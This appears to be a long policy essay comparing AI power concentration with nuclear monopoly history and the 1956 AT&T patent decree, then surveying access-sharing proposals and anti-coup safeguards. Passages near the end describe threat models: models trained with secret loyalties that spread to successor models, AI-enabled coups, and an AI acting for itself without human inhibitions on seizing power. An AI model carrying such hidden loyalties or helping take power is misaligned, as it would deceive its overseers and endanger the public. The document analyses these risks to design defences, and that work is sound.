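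An AI developer estimating its own lead could make the same mistake. It knows in detail how hard its model was to build, and it may know that rivals are short of chips, but it knows much less about how they are getting around the shortage.

### How the Soviet Union caught up

The most important secret, that an atomic bomb could work, became public on 6 August 1945, when an American plane dropped one on Hiroshima. If a project costs 1 billion roubles and has a 25% chance of working, it is worth starting only if success would be worth at least 4 billion. Once somebody else has shown that it works, success only has to be worth a little over 1 billion. Steury calls this certainty an "incalculable advantage". Within days the American government published an official account of the Manhattan Project, which explained its general methods but left out the design of the bomb.

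Spies supplied much of what the account omitted. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, before anyone had tested it. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy, but Soviet physicists had been working on the problem since the middle of the war and could have designed a bomb themselves. The second device they tested, in September 1951, was largely their own design and yielded 38 kilotons, compared with about 20 for the first.

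The industrial work took longest, and stolen papers helped less with that. The United States had ore with a uranium content of 50% or more, while Soviet plants often had to use ore with 1% or 2%, so they processed 50 to 100 tonnes of ore for each tonne of uranium instead of at most two. German scientists whom the Soviet Union had captured or recruited helped purify the uranium. Prisoners did much of the mining and construction.

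The historian David Holloway estimated that without espionage the Soviet Union would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. The American stockpile reached 438 bombs in 1951 and 841 in 1952, so the spies may have ended the monopoly just before the United States had enough bombs to exploit it. The size of a lead when it ends can matter more than its average size, particularly if the leader's strength is growing quickly.

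### Proposals to use the monopoly

Some prominent people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, and hoped the threat would be enough. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking first. *The Abruptness of Nuclear Weapons*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes his remark, "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?"

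The hard-line plan Bostrom describes was to build many more bombs, then threaten to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme, and carry out the threat if necessary. The United States would have had to find the Soviet plants, several of them deep inside the country, and accept that the Soviet army might respond by occupying much of Western Europe. Moscow understood the danger, and Gordin suggests that this is why the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, hinted in 1947 that the atomic secret was no longer a secret, and why the Soviet government kept quiet in 1949, when it actually had a bomb but no stockpile.

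The best evidence that the United States was also unwilling comes from 1950, just after the monopoly ended. At the end of that year the United States had 299 bombs, and the Soviet Union probably had about five. In April NSC-68, a secret policy paper, rejected preventive war, partly because an atomic attack alone probably would not make the Soviet government surrender, and partly because many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant. In August Truman's navy secretary publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned the speech.

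One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought the decisive obstacle to an American attack was that voters would not have accepted killing millions of people except in self-defence. He concluded that whether something is a decisive strategic advantage depends partly on its holder's values. Wrong forecasts may also have discouraged an American attack. An official who believed the monopoly would last until 1953 had little reason to attack in 1949, and the CIA was also reporting that a Soviet attack on the West was unlikely.

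The two explanations apply to different years. In 1947 the United States could not have carried out the hard-line plan even if Truman had wanted to. By 1950 it could have done terrible damage but could not be sure of winning, and its leaders had moral as well as military objections. It never had both a monopoly and an arsenal that its own planners considered sufficient, so the case can't show what a government would do with a decisive advantage.

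Bostrom thinks a country would be much more tempted to disarm every other country if it could do so at the press of a button, without hurting anybody. He also lists reasons why people hesitate to seize power even when they can. States rarely gamble everything they have for a chance of more. Conspirators also have to fear each other, because if 60 people out of 100 can take power from the other 40, 35 of those 60 can do the same to the remaining 25. He argues that an AI system acting for itself might have none of these inhibitions. A human ruler with an excellent AI adviser would keep most of them, but might be less uncertain about whether the plan would work.

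### Britain loses access

The United States had built the bomb with British help. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out that a bomb would need only a small amount of one kind of uranium, and a British committee's report the next year helped persuade Washington that a bomb was worth a major effort. In 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed at Quebec that their countries would pool their work and that neither would use the weapon against a third country without the other's consent. In September 1944 they agreed in a private memorandum to continue full collaboration after the war.

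Congress ended most of that collaboration with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The Act gave a civilian commission ownership of the country's bomb-making materials and plants, and made it a crime to share information about them with any foreign country, including Britain. Most members of Congress did not know about the wartime agreements, and American officials had misfiled their copy of the 1944 memorandum. McMahon later said he would have written the law differently if he had known about the agreements.

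Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952. Although Britain was an American ally and had taken part in the Manhattan Project, it got the bomb three years later than the Soviet Union, which had spied on the project. Britain had less money for the work and began its weapons programme later, but it still had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and their knowledge could not be taken back.

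Britain could also bargain with its share of the uranium from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948 it let the United States have all of the Congo's output for two years and gave up its right to be consulted before America used the bomb, in return for limited technical information. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had more to offer because it had tested its own hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet launch of a satellite had given the United States more reason to want help.

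A country that relies on an ally's AI models could lose them in the same way, without a quarrel between the two governments. The American order of June 2026 covered all foreign nationals, including those from friendly countries. Britain's experience suggests that a promise from the executive is weak protection if the legislature doesn't know about it. Supplying something the ally needs, such as chips, electricity or specialised equipment, might protect access better.

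### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

While Congress was closing off the American programme to allies, the State Department was working out how to place the programme's most dangerous parts under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces such proposals back to the physicist Niels Bohr in July 1944. In January 1946 the secretary of state appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, which asked a panel of advisers led by Lilienthal to produce a plan. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, supplied most of the technical ideas.

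The planners had to decide how to check that no country was secretly making bombs. Groves had told a Senate committee that inspectors would have to go "into every man's house", according to Time's *The Atomic Age*. Lilienthal's panel also doubted that inspection could work on its own. If governments could own uranium mines and large reactors for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to prove that a legal plant had an illegal purpose.

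The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could still do safer work, such as using small reactors for research. Any uranium mine outside the authority's control would itself be a violation, so an inspector who found one would need no further proof. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would have plants on theirs, and perhaps a year's warning before anyone had a usable arsenal.

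Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of the report but added swift penalties for countries that broke the rules, which the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. He argued that a law without enforcement was worthless. Acheson and Lilienthal feared that the addition would give the Soviet Union a reason to reject the plan.

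Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a proposal that reversed the order.

| | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Survey of uranium and a working system of control | Treaty banning atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Disposed of once the controls worked | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
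| Dangerous plants | Owned or managed by the authority | Left to national governments |
| Enforcement | International inspectors and penalties, with no veto | National laws, with the veto intact |

Each country wanted the other to take the larger risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its mines and laboratories while the United States still had bombs that could destroy them. Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. Dividing the exchange into smaller steps might have helped, but after the last step the Americans would still know how to make a bomb, and the Soviet Union would not have tested one.

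Stalin also expected to lose any vote. Western countries and their allies had a majority in both the Security Council and the General Assembly, so he had little reason to think an international authority would be neutral. The United States tested two more bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the talks. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect without Soviet agreement, and the talks petered out over the next few years.

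Better drafting probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima and disliked letting foreigners inspect anything. The Senate might also have refused to give up American bombs. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe blame the plan's failure on the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. They still consider the period remarkable because influential people in the leading country seriously discussed giving up a monopoly.

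Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to entrench American dominance. They contrast it with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which both superpowers supported once each could destroy the other and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. That treaty has been much more successful, but it left the countries that already had nuclear weapons in a privileged position. Countries without access to the best AI might not welcome a similar agreement among leading countries to exclude others.

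### International proposals for AI

Proposals for governing AI borrow different parts of these plans, and they differ most in who could use the best models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes four possible bodies. One would build expert agreement about the risks, another would set standards and perhaps check that countries followed them, and a third would support safety research. Only the fourth, a partnership called the Frontier AI Collaborative, would develop or buy advanced models to give more countries access.

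An inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023, could reduce the danger from AI without widening access. Its inspectors might confirm that a company followed the rules while that company remained the only one able to ask its model questions. A joint laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics, would give its members a model of their own. Under "Chips for Peace", a plan by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz also discusses, countries that regulate dangerous AI at home would share in the benefits, and those that refused would have trouble buying chips.

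Emery-Xu and colleagues return to the Acheson-Lilienthal report and propose international control of dangerous technology. In a similar scenario from *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a LessWrong post, the countries with nuclear weapons agree to do all frontier AI development in one complex of data centres and to inspect each other for secret projects. One site would be easier to watch than several, but a host government that seized it would control all the frontier AI developed there. Lilienthal's panel wanted to scatter its nuclear plants for that reason. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is closer to the panel's approach. It recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and giving many parties access to frontier AI.

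Stalin's worry about being outvoted would also apply to a joint AI project. If eleven countries owned a model together and decided by majority which questions it should work on first, a country that was always in a minority of two would have a vote and pay its share but get very little computing time. Giving each member a fixed share of computing time for questions of its own choosing would protect that country better, but it would also make it harder to stop a member from asking the model to design a weapon.

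Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence rather than a shared institution. They argue that a country that saw a rival about to gain control of superintelligent AI could sabotage the rival's data centres, and that fear of this might deter every country from trying. The Soviet Union had no comparable way to reach American reactors in 1946, but its army in Europe made an American attack much riskier. The threat of sabotage works only if a country can tell in time that its rival is about to succeed.

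The United States and China have agreed to something far more modest. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. Such a channel can help one government warn the other about an accident, but it gives neither a right to inspect the other's data centres or use its models, so it does nothing directly to widen access. It might still build some of the trust that a larger agreement would need.

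### Where the comparison fails

Atomic weapons left physical evidence. On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters, and within three weeks Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. A large data centre is also easy to find, because it uses as much electricity as a city. But from outside, training a dangerous model looks much like training a harmless one or answering customers' questions, and a model that passes some threshold leaves no physical trace to detect from a distance. Even good physical evidence can fail to persuade people who think they already know the answer, as the case of the Bitterfeld calcium shows.

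AI is also easier to copy. After Fuchs's description of the bomb reached Moscow, the Soviet Union took four years to test one because it still had to make the plutonium, whereas a stolen AI model needs only computers to run on. Ord, in another work Hatz covers, generalizes from the security failures at Los Alamos and expects rival AI projects to stay close behind even a very secretive leader. If he is right, an AI monopoly is likely to be shorter than the nuclear one, although its holder could do more each month.

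In 1946 reactors did not yet supply electricity to homes or factories, so governments could have handed them to an international authority without making anyone poorer. AI already has hundreds of millions of users, and a country that gave up its best models would lose medical research and software along with any weapons. Lilienthal's panel could at least separate dangerous plants from fairly safe ones. The same AI model can help design a vaccine or a pathogen, so an international authority would often have to judge individual questions put to a model instead of whole plants. Whoever judged them would gain much of the power that the authority was meant to keep from any one country.

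The difference in ownership between nuclear weapons and AI may be the easiest to exaggerate. The American government owned its bombs, its plants and a town of 40,000 people at Oak Ridge, so Truman could offer to put them under international control. Private companies own the leading American AI models, and an international agreement would have to bind them too. But the atomic programme also relied on private companies. In early 1947 contractors employed about 38,000 of its roughly 44,000 people, and companies such as General Electric and Monsanto ran major sites. The government kept control through its contracts and the McMahon Act. It could try to control AI companies in the same way, though they would have far more to lose than a contractor did and could afford to fight it in court.

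## The 1956 AT&T patent decree and proposals to widen access to AI

AT&T, the telephone monopoly, was one of the private companies behind the American nuclear programme, and its research arm ran the Sandia weapons laboratory. The Defense Department valued this work so highly that it helped the company survive an antitrust suit almost intact. Under the January 1956 settlement, AT&T kept its monopoly but had to let other companies use its existing patents for free. Economists have since measured what other inventors did with those patents, so the case is unusually good evidence for judging proposals to widen access to AI.

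### The monopoly and its laboratory

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, describe how AT&T controlled every stage of the telephone business. It owned or controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of the local ones. Its telephone companies bought all their equipment from another subsidiary, Western Electric, which made over 90% of American telephone equipment. AT&T's research arm, Bell Laboratories, designed the equipment.

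Bell Labs had 6,000 staff in 1950. About a third were scientists and engineers, roughly 1% of the US total. Its founders did not know which branch of science would help with telephones, so they funded basic research in many. Its staff invented the transistor in 1947 and the solar cell in 1954. Many of their results were of no use to a telephone company. In 1934 the federal regulator found that AT&T owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used fewer than half of them.

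In January 1949 the government sued AT&T for monopolising telephone equipment, partly by refusing to license its patents. The government wanted Western Electric separated from AT&T and split into three competing companies. In 1952 AT&T got the suit frozen because of the Korean War, with the Defense Department's support. The attorney general in the next administration asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and the government eventually accepted roughly what the company had offered.

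The settlement let any applicant use AT&T's existing patents without paying, except for three large companies that already had agreements to exchange patents with it. This freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all American patents in force. AT&T had to license its later patents at reasonable royalties and stay out of other industries, but it kept Western Electric. Investors do not seem to have thought the settlement would do AT&T great harm. In early 1954, as settlement talks began, its shares outperformed those of other large companies by about 11%, probably because a break-up now looked unlikely.

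A machine tool maker needed only legal permission to use AT&T's patents, since anyone could read them, but a telephone maker also needed customers, because AT&T owned most of the companies that bought telephones. A patent lasted 17 years, far longer than any AI developer's lead. AT&T used its patents as a source of power by charging royalties of 1% to 6% of a product's price, and less if the other company had patents to offer in exchange. Its monopoly rested mainly on the telephone network and lasted more than twenty years after the patents became free. The monopoly ended only when the government sued again in 1974 and broke up the company in the early 1980s.

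### What other inventors did with the patents

An inventor who builds on a patent has to cite it, even if it is free to use. Watzinger and colleagues therefore used citations as a rough measure of later inventions. They compared 4,533 AT&T patents published before the suit with 70,180 non-AT&T patents, matched by year of publication, technology and number of citations up to 1949.

Until 1954 other companies cited both groups about equally often. Citations to AT&T's patents then rose, and stayed higher until about 1960, when the average patent in the group expired. Watzinger and colleagues estimate that without the settlement each patent would have received 0.115 citations a year from other companies. It actually received 0.02 more, an increase of

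0.02 ÷ 0.115 ≈ 17%

or one extra citation a year for every 50 patents. General Electric and three other companies that already had access to the patents did not cite them more than before. If AT&T's technologies had simply become more fashionable, those companies should have cited them more as well.

Small newcomers gained the most. Citations from inventors and companies that had few patents and had started patenting within the previous ten years rose by 32%, while citations from everyone else rose by 6%. Before 1956, a large company could get a cheap licence by offering its own patents in exchange, but a new company had little to offer.

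There was no measurable gain in telephone equipment, although 42% of the patents were in that field and it was the subject of the lawsuit. AT&T's local telephone companies, which had 85% of the market, refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made. A free licence might save a rival the royalty, but the rival still could not sell telephones to those companies' customers for use on their lines. A witness told Congress that permission to make a product was "rather a useless thing" without a market to sell it in. In the version of their study published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues also found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

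Watzinger and colleagues also compared narrow categories of technology. In categories where AT&T had a freed patent, other companies' patenting rose by about a quarter compared with similar categories, and it stayed higher after the patents expired. This evidence is weaker, because the rise began in 1953, before anyone knew the terms of the settlement.

AT&T built slightly less on its own patents after 1955, but Bell Labs' staff grew from 10,000 to 12,000 over the next five years. AT&T had little reason to cut research, because regulators set its prices to give it a return on its investment. An AI developer has no such guarantee, so it might spend less on its next model if it had to share every one.

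### German patents in American hands

The United States had already tried a harsher form of compulsory licensing on German companies. In November 1918 Congress let the government confiscate all patents owned by wartime enemies, and American firms could apply to use them. In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) studied 727 chemical patents that 326 firms licensed between 1919 and 1926. They sorted nearly 130,000 patents into narrow categories of chemistry and found that American invention rose by about 20% in categories with a licensed patent.

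French inventors, who could not get these licences, showed no such increase. The American firms chose which patents to license, so they might have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. But Moser and Voena's tests suggest that the firms mostly chose fields in which American chemists were weak, which would make the estimate too low.

The licensing does not seem to have discouraged German inventors. Baten, Bianchi and Moser associate it with a 28% increase in invention in Germany (*Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention*). But the owners could regard the confiscation as a consequence of losing a war, and they might have reacted differently to a permanent rule covering all their inventions.

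### What a patent licence leaves out

The full effect on American chemistry took eight or nine years to appear. Moser and Voena describe a 1923 court case in which Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, tried and failed to make a gout drug from a confiscated German patent. The German company BASF had left crucial information out of its patent on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser, and American firms needed nearly a decade to reproduce the process. Du Pont benefited about four times as much from patents it licensed itself as from those licensed by other firms, which suggests that it learned by making the products.

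AT&T taught its know-how when it licensed the transistor. In April 1952, while the antitrust suit was still pending, it held a nine-day course for more than 100 people from almost 40 companies. More than 30 companies then paid $25,000 each for a licence, as an advance on royalties. At the original rate of 5%, that covered each company's first $500,000 of transistor sales. One licensee, the struggling young company Sony, sold over 1.5 million pocket radios within a few years.

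Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, found that inventions building on the transistor increased sharply after 1952. Companies that had attended the course had the largest increase relative to their usual patenting, but companies that had not attended produced most of the extra inventions. So both the teaching and the licences seem to have mattered. Inventions did not increase further when AT&T cut the royalty to 2% in 1953. This suggests that charging a moderate price for AI may do less harm than refusing to sell or explain it.

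A licence may also exclude the owner's later inventions. The 1956 decree made patents free only if they were published before the settlement, and from early 1955 AT&T seems to have delayed its pending applications so that they would miss the deadline. A developer that expected to be required to share its existing models could similarly delay finishing a new one.

A patent explains how to make something but may omit a vital step. An AI model's weights have almost the opposite gap, because they work as soon as someone loads them onto suitable computers but do not show how the developer produced them. An open-weight model should therefore spread much faster than German chemistry did, though its users may still be unable to build a better one.

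### Whether central control slows discovery

The gains by small newcomers fit a broader argument by the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise* (2025), he argues that major discoveries come from many people trying different things, and that concentrating AI in a few hands could waste much of its economic potential.

Frey's main historical evidence is the Soviet Union, which put the first satellite and the first person into space but fell behind as computers spread. Central authorities directed Soviet microelectronics from Zelenograd, a planned city near Moscow, while companies in Silicon Valley tried competing ideas. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, Frey argues that planners can run standardised operations but lack the knowledge of people on the spot, and struggle when nobody can tell which technology will succeed.

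The Soviet space programme shows that central control can work very well when the goal is clear, but in 1960 nobody could have listed the uses of a cheap computer. The Soviet Union also had almost no private companies and limited access to Western equipment, so its failure in computing can't show how much harm central control did by itself.

Bell Labs is a more awkward case for Frey, because a monopoly's laboratory invented the transistor, but other companies, including Sony, developed many of its uses. A rich central laboratory may be good at making a discovery but much less good at finding all its uses.

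The owner of a powerful AI model could reply that it can run many experiments at once, as OpenAI did with its 4,000 mathematical problems. That would weaken Frey's argument if copies of the model explored different ideas, but they might all make the same mistakes. Frey gives the example of a language model trained in 1633, which would have repeated the claim that the sun goes round the Earth. The owner would also still choose the problems.

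Some of Frey's evidence about AI is already out of date. He cited scores of about 5% on ARC, a test of abstract puzzles, as a sign that making language models larger was not enough. In July 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the test's first version. New methods as well as larger models produced that improvement, which partly supports his argument, but a few large companies developed many of those methods.

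### What each proposal would share

People who want to widen access to AI propose to share quite different things.

| Proposal | What others would get | What the developer would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | The model | Training methods, newer models and computing power |
| Non-discriminatory access | The answers | The model, and the choice of what to sell |
| Antitrust break-up | The means of production and perhaps the model, for a few competitors | Its share of both |
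| Public computing | The means of production | Its own models and chips |
| A public model | The answers, and the model if its weights are open | Its own models and chips |
| Windfall clause | Some of the money | Everything else |

### Open weights

On 24 July 2026, a group of 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. According to Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, the letter urged wider use of open-weight models. It also asked the government to expand access to computing, pay for datasets and testing tools, and avoid restrictions that might slow development. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August.

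Open weights would protect users from some of the dangers of restricted access. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer raises prices or the government orders the developer to switch off its service. The hospital also does not have to send patient records to the developer. But the developer can publish an old model and keep a better one for itself, so open weights do not necessarily end exclusive access.

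The AT&T case suggests that old knowledge can still be valuable. The patents in the main comparison were seven to 17 years old in 1956, and newcomers still built on them. Most of the benefit appeared in industries that AT&T had not entered. An AI developer's older models might likewise help a company that makes farm machinery or medical devices, while doing little for a competitor trying to build a better model.

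Truthout, which is critical of large technology companies, objects that the letter relies on the good reputation of open-source software. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires an open-source AI system to come with its complete training code and detailed information about its data. Most open-weight releases include neither, and the users who get these models have no say in how the company makes the next one.

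The most serious objection to open weights is that they can be misused. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can fix it for every customer or switch the model off, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Someone with enough skill can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards and share the altered version. The AT&T case doesn't help in judging this risk, because anyone could already read the patents, and the settlement only let more people legally use what was in them.

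One reply is that secrecy is also dangerous. Truthout points out that the operator of a closed model can hide the model's flaws from the public. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski takes the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but wants more researchers to study the best models. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he argues that medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

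This reply works best when outsiders can find a problem and somebody can then repair it. A bank can fix its software if a model helps an attacker break in, but if a model helps someone make a new pathogen, a vaccine might take months or years. A developer might reasonably publish a model that adds little to what attackers can already get, and hold back one that helps a lot with biological weapons. Releasing models after a delay would give defenders time to prepare, but would also preserve some of the developer's advantage.

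Open weights also leave computing power concentrated. Truthout notes that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the leading suppliers of AI chips and cloud computing, have all signed the letter. They have a commercial reason to favour open models, since people who download a large one usually need to buy chips or rent computers to run it. Their support suggests that open weights would not threaten their position much, though their commercial interest doesn't make the letter wrong.

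A company with a free model and no chips is in a similar position to a telephone maker with a free licence and no network. But cloud companies will normally rent computers to anyone who pays, while AT&T refused to connect a rival's telephone at any price. The two situations would be much closer if chips became so scarce that their owners kept them for themselves.

### Equal access to answers

A rule of non-discriminatory access would require a developer to sell to everyone on the same terms. The 1956 settlement had a similar rule for AT&T's later patents. Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention* reports that the US government also licensed the confiscated German patents "upon equal terms" to any genuine American person or company. An AI rule limited to Americans in this way would protect a small American company from favouritism but would not help foreigners.

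The rule would prevent a developer from giving one bank a better model than its competitors. It would also conflict with screening users for security. A compromise would be to publish the conditions for access to dangerous capabilities and admit everyone who meets them.

Equal terms are hard to enforce when the developer competes with its customers. Suppose it charges every drug company $10 million for a large search, including its own drug division. The division's payment stays within the group, so the search costs the group only the computing, perhaps $2 million, while an outside company pays the full $10 million. AT&T had a similar advantage when its own telephone companies were Western Electric's main customers.

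Customers may also get worse answers at the same price without noticing. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy that could silently reduce the quality of some responses to people who seemed to be using its model to train a competing one. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. An inspector could look for this by sending identical questions from several accounts, but a rule about equal sales would not apply if the developer kept its best model off the market.

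### Breaking up the owner

Watzinger and colleagues conclude that compulsory licensing can't open a market by itself when the patent owner also controls the customers. Antitrust law can deal with this by changing ownership. In AI, a court might separate a model developer from a cloud company, or bar a chip supplier from serving only one developer. Frey credits American antitrust policy, including the later break-up of AT&T, with making room for the companies that built the internet and software industries.

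If a court broke up an AI company, it could give each part a complete copy of the company's model, which is impossible with a factory. The court would still have to divide the chips and staff. Several companies instead of one would then have to guard the model, so the break-up might make theft more likely.

The first AT&T suit took seven years to settle, and the break-up came more than thirty years after the government first asked for one. An AI model would be obsolete long before a case that slow ended. Antitrust action is probably better suited to chips and data centres, which stay useful for longer, and to exclusive contracts, which a court can cancel quickly. It also needs a government that wants to win, and in the 1950s the Defense Department argued that national security required that AT&T not be broken up. An AI company that supplies the military could expect similar support.

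### Public computing and public models

Konwinski doubts that universities can do frontier research on their own, since a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars. He proposes a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share large computers and advanced models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it.

He admits that the commons could not match the budgets of the largest developers, but hopes that a shortage of computing would push its researchers towards new ideas. That is plausible if the next important advance needs an unusual approach and moderate computing, but the commons would stay behind if it needs the world's largest computers.

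A public model could be useful without being the best. Like a cheap open-weight model, it would limit what the leading developer could charge, and everyone could still use it if private companies withdrew their models. But a government that ran the only public model could refuse access to its critics or slant the answers.

Somebody also has to decide who uses shared computers. A committee with a million computing hours to give away and requests for ten million would have to reject most of them. A single committee could become a smaller version of Zelenograd. Several independent funders would be less efficient, but a researcher rejected by one could apply to another.

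### Sharing the profits

Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. For example, a company might promise half of any annual profit above $1 trillion. If it made $1.5 trillion, it would owe $250 billion, or about $30 for each person in the world.

The promise would cost almost nothing today. Anthropic expected an operating profit for the second quarter of 2026 equivalent to about $2.2 billion a year, or about 1/450 of that threshold. So companies might agree to the promise now, while nobody knows which of them will get rich. But a developer that spent all its income on chips and new models could become very powerful without reporting a large profit.

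A windfall clause also shares only money. After 1858 the East India Company's shareholders received a dividend but had no part in governing India. People who lived on payments from an AI company would similarly have an income but no right to question the model or decide what it worked on. If the company stopped paying, they would need a court or government still strong enough to make it pay.

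## Proposed checks on those who hold privileged access

Even if open weights, antitrust cases and public computing spread AI widely, governments would probably want to keep some capabilities from most people, such as the ability to design a new pathogen. But somebody would still hold the model that could do this, and would have an advantage over everyone else.

In Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing access to a dangerous capability among several bodies that do not answer to one another. They argue that wider access makes it more likely that a terrorist or a hostile government gets the capability, while a person with sole access may use it to take power. They also warn that denying everyone access may be no safer, because anyone who got around the restriction would be the only user.

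Under one proposal, how widely a capability is shared would depend on what it does. Only a few people would have access to weapons research, and several government bodies would monitor it. A model that is good at hacking would go first to people who secure critical systems, much as Mythos Preview did. A developer's own staff and auditors would get its AI research tools, so that no executive could build something these people were unable to detect. Strategic advice would go to the public wherever possible, on the view that wide access to it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

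### Limits inside the developer

Developers write model specs, which describe how a model should behave, and train the model to follow them. Forethought wants these specs to require models to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Some dangerous acts may be legal, so the spec would have to forbid them separately. The main example is inserting a secret loyalty, which means training a model to serve one person's interests while it appears to follow the ordinary rules. Such a model could pass the loyalty on to models it helps build, and eventually to military systems.

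A spec also needs an interpreter when its meaning is unclear. If models follow what the writers meant, they may act on intentions that nobody else knew about. If models obey a committee, the committee could use them to stage a coup. If models rely on their own reading of the text, a clever user may find a loophole. Forethought does not choose between these options, and recommends testing the rules on a huge number of strange cases before anyone depends on them.

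A rule trained into a model does little to stop someone who can get a version without it. Forethought considers senior executives the most serious threat here. It suggests that a developer either avoid making an unrestricted version or log every use of it and require several people to approve each use. Different teams would control different stages of training. The developer would also store a hash of the finished model's weights in several places, so that people could later check whether anyone had altered the weights.

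The hash would not reveal a secret loyalty inserted earlier. To look for one, auditors would need to examine the model's internals, its training data and preferably the code that produced it. Strict controls would also slow down a lot of harmless research, because researchers often retrain models slightly in their ordinary work, and this can remove safeguards.

Forethought also proposes that developers disclose what their internal models can do, who uses them, for what purpose and with how much computing. Many employees, government officials, legislators from all the major parties and expert bodies would see the details, and the public would see a redacted version. Inspectors could compare the reported computing use with the developer's total capacity. If a developer has 10 million chip-hours a week and can account for only nine million, inspectors could ask how the rest was used. Parliament's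 oversight of the East India Company similarly began with disclosure. It obtained the right to read the company's letters 11 years before it could change the directors' orders.

Giving auditors access to a model allows closer oversight than disclosure does, because they can ask the model how an executive might misuse it and then look for signs of that plan. Forethought proposes that trusted outsiders have the same level of access as the developer's executives and the head of state. If the outsiders can't have a capability, they should at least be able to monitor its use. Equal access would have to include computing power as well as the model.

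### Limits on governments

A president may be as dangerous as a chief executive, so Forethought also proposes rules for governments. The armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers so that one supplier's secret loyalties would not affect every weapon. Five drone makers would offer little protection if they all used the same developer's model, so Forethought also calls for several independent AI projects. No single person would command enough AI weapons to stage a coup. For example, human officers might each control a small group of machines, or several officials might have to approve any large operation.

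Forethought proposes technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. A committee with formal authority over an AI system has little real authority if it can't understand the system. Courts might get the power to veto unlawful orders to AI weapons, but judges would need expert help to use it in time.

Another rule would stop officials from using government AI to benefit a party or politician. This would be easy to apply to a request for campaign slogans, but much harder to apply to a plan for repairing roads in closely contested districts a few months before an election, because the repairs are both a public service and a good way to win votes.

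Forethought advises against merging the leading AI projects into one unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. A merged project would understand its own models far better than anyone else, so outsiders could not audit them reliably. If a government went ahead with a merger, Forethought would prefer a partnership with private companies to nationalisation, and would let several organisations sell access to the project's models. Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries would oversee the project. Forethought also mentions the wartime Quebec Agreement as a model for sharing decisions between countries, although Britain gave up its veto under that agreement less than five years later.

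| Measure | Main danger it addresses | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the model spec | A user asks for help in taking power | The developer's management |
| Limits on executives | An executive uses an unrestricted model or inserts a secret loyalty | Management, if it can replace the staff who enforce them |
| Disclosure | Outsiders don't know what the model can do | Management if it is voluntary, the legislature if it is law |
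| Access for independent bodies | One group has far better advice than its opponents | The developer, or a government that orders it to stop |
| Several suppliers | One supplier controls the state's AI | The officials who buy it |
| Oversight by legislature and courts | A head of government misuses AI | A compliant legislature, or a leader who ignores the courts |
| Ban on partisan use | Incumbents use public AI to stay in office | The head of government if it is policy, the legislature if it is law |

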